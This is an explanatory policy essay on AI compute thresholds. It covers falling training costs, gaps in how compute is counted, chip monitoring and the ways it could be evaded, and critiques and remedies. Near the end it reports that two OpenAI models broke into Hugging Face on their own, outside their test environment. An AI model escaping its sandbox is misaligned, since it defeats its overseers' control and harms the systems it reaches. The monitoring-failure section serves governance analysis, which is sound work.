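The table starts with an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. It shows how long it would take for that requirement to fall to 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, and to an amount that a small group of H100s could supply in a year at 40% of full speed.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | 10^25 FLOP | 100 H100s for a year | Eight H100s for a year |
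|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | 5.1 years | 9.7 years | 15 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.0 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 year | 1.9 years | 3.0 years |

The slowest rate comes from Patel and Han's small experiments, and threefold has the broadest support. Faster chips would shorten the last two columns.

Small developers may have to wait longer than this, because some methods save less compute at small scale. Suppose a new method is worth a thousandfold increase in compute in a run of 10^26 FLOP, and its advantage shrinks about 2.4-fold with every tenfold cut in compute, as the Transformer's does. Matching a 10^26 FLOP model trained with the old method then takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP with the new one. The saving is 140-fold rather than a thousandfold, because the new method's advantage is smaller in a run of that size.

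Rates of progress measured in large training runs can therefore lead analysts to underestimate how long thresholds stay useful. Estimates that track the smallest run to reach a given score are less prone to this error because they directly measure the fall in required compute.

### What the count leaves out

Total training compute can miss much of what makes a model capable. The European and Californian rules count training after pretraining, which matters for a model like Reflection's Beam. Its pretraining took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and its reinforcement learning used about 1.7 times as much chip time. If the chips worked equally fast in both stages, the total was about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold. Counting slightly differently could put Beam above it.

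Some of the strongest models may be below the American thresholds. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters on each token, so its pretraining would pass 10^26 FLOP only with 160 trillion tokens of text. Qwen3-8B, which had an unusually long training run, was trained on 36 trillion. Unless Moonshot used several times as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, is probably exempt from the main duties in California and New York.

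Reasoning training makes total training compute a less informative measure of what a model can do. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated for Epoch AI in 2025 that training a model to reason step by step improved its results about as much as ten times the pretraining compute would have. Their estimate covers tests in subjects such as mathematics and science, where reasoning helps most. On such tests, a reasoning model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining could match a model without reasoning training that used 2 × 10^25, although the reasoning training might take far less compute than the difference.

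Training thresholds don't count the compute people use to run the finished model. A million tokens of reasoning from a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 takes 7.4 × 10^16 FLOP, or about three minutes on an H100 at 40% of full speed. A thousand attempts of that length would take about two days on the same chip. Chips often work less efficiently when generating text, but a small company could afford even ten times as much chip time. Regulators would have more warning if dangerous results took millions of such attempts, because only large clusters could run them.

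Developers can avoid the threshold with even less compute by building on an existing model. The European Commission's guidelines suggest that a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, a third is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Training it on another 100 billion tokens would use only 2% of that limit, and far less training can greatly improve a particular skill. California counts the compute used for the original run as well as later changes, but if the original model was below the threshold, a small modification will usually leave the total below it too. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, creates a similar gap.

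All these rules also depend on developers to report their own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that neither the EU nor the United States had an independent technical way to check those figures.

### When monitoring fails

Governments could monitor chips as well as require reports. *The Closing Window* examines a strict version of this, in which countries ban training runs above a set size, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and check one another's compliance. Such an agreement works only while dangerous models need large clusters and models below the limit stay safe.

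The paper sorts the ways compute thresholds and monitoring could fail by how easily governments could undo the damage. If someone defeats the monitoring equipment, inspectors can demand fuller access or, as a last resort, have the chips switched off. Chips that have spread to hidden sites are difficult to recover, and it is almost impossible to take back better algorithms or published models.

Developers could also escape monitoring by training across many small sites, each below the size that governments monitor. The paper suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or having internet providers help spot unusual data transfers. As methods improve, the limits would have to shrink, which would bring many more owners under inspection and make the system more intrusive.

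Monitoring becomes much harder once a dangerous model exists. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train it but only a few to run it. The parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, roughly the storage of a laptop, and training produces many copies. Nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy has been deleted. *The Closing Window* therefore recommends preventing the training of such models rather than containing them afterwards.

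It also argues that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so governments should start early by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated and developing ways to monitor use. These steps are fairly cheap and would also support weaker policies. The full plan, however, needs restrictions on AI research and inspections that the major powers are unlikely to accept today, although the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites.

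Cloud companies already record chip hours and power use, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. But nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who try to disguise their work. Meters built into chips would be harder to fool, but the paper cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

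On that schedule, chip meters would be common in 5.5 to eight years. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then 5.5 years from now 19 H100s running for a year could reach an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, and eight years from now just over one H100 could. Meters would come too late to contain abilities at today's frontier, but they could still help governments watch the largest runs of the 2030s.

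### Is compute the wrong thing to measure?

Some critics think thresholds measure the wrong thing from the start. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the AI researcher Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models often outperform much larger, older ones, and thresholds mainly count the compute used in training, although developers can improve a model afterwards. Hooker recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

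Later evidence supports much of this. Compute explained only about a third of the variation in scores among the models Mertens and colleagues studied. It is a better guide to which developers could reach the frontier than to how two particular models compare.

Gupta and Reddie (2026) object more broadly, in *The LLM Mirage*, that military danger often comes from small systems built for one task. Ukraine's forces use models with millions of parameters on small processors about a fourteenth as powerful as Nvidia's H200. A Chinese dataset called Zhousidun is meant for training programs to find radar and missile equipment in pictures of American and allied destroyers. No threshold for general-purpose models would cover Ukraine's models or programs trained on Zhousidun.

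These examples show that compute thresholds can't be a complete policy on military AI. They are weaker evidence about the models the thresholds are meant for, which are general models that might help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Gupta and Reddie also cite Chinese models trained on chips that complied with export rules. But the early compliant chips were nearly as good for training as the banned ones, so these models are better evidence that the rules were badly drawn than that compute matters little.

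Their political argument is stronger. When a law doesn't say which harm it is meant to prevent, officials can change its threshold for other reasons. The Commerce Department published rules on the worldwide spread of AI chips and models in January 2025 and announced within four months that it would withdraw them, citing the burden on industry and diplomatic relations. The pressure to raise the European threshold to help local companies is a similar case.

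### What each remedy would cost

The most direct response to better algorithms is to lower the threshold every year. If lawmakers cut a 10^26 threshold threefold a year, it would be about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. If the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, they would reach 8 × 10^27 in the same period. Rules meant for the biggest companies would then cover developers using 1/720 as much compute as the largest runs. Small laboratories would have to pay for reports, secure facilities and outside testing, and regulators would have to check many harmless models. Lawmakers would also have to choose how fast to lower the threshold, although estimates of algorithmic progress range from less than twofold to more than tenfold a year.

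Tests of what a model can do avoid this problem, because an ability is equally dangerous however little compute it took. Gupta and Reddie want the government to maintain regularly updated tests for weapons-related abilities. But a developer can estimate compute before training starts, whereas it can test a model only after at least part of its training, when copies already exist. Tests can also miss abilities, and *The Closing Window* points out that scores are hard to translate into levels of risk. Testing every model would be expensive, so a compute threshold remains useful for deciding which to test first. The EU's presumption already works roughly this way, since developers can object to it and the Commission can designate smaller models.

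Duties that apply to whole companies depend less on the size of any one training run. A law could cover every developer that spends heavily on AI research, including its small models, secret methods and internal use. California and New York partly do this by using a revenue test, but they still require a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Removing that requirement would extend the laws to large companies that train efficiently enough to stay below it. This would intrude more on ordinary business, and a revenue test would still miss start-ups and groups that give their models away.

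An incident this summer shows why supervision should begin before a model goes on sale. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own, outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai.

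Protecting algorithmic secrets would slow the access effect. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023, so new methods now spread more through leaks, job changes and independent discovery. If secrecy slowed outsiders' algorithmic progress from threefold to 1.7-fold a year, the compute needed for a given ability would take more than four years to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, instead of two. But secrecy would also make it harder for outside researchers to check companies' safety claims, and it would give the leading companies more power over everyone else. Ideas are also easier to take out of a building than chips, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists how to secure algorithmic secrets as an open research problem.

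If dangerous abilities will spread anyway, governments can prepare for them. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and software makers can use the best models to find flaws before attackers with weaker models do. These defences work regardless of how much compute was used to train a model. They cost money, and some require unwelcome powers. Protecting people from manipulation by AI, for example, might mean monitoring private messages.

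Preparation is most promising where defenders can act quickly. A software company can repair a flaw in days if it learns of the flaw before attackers do. Barnett and Scher think new biological weapons may be much easier to make than to defend against. A vaccine also takes far longer to produce and distribute than a software update. A few months' warning from the largest training runs could be enough to fix many programs but not to protect a population from a new disease. For dangers like this, governments have more reason to restrict the publication of model parameters and access to laboratory materials before the ability to cause them spreads.
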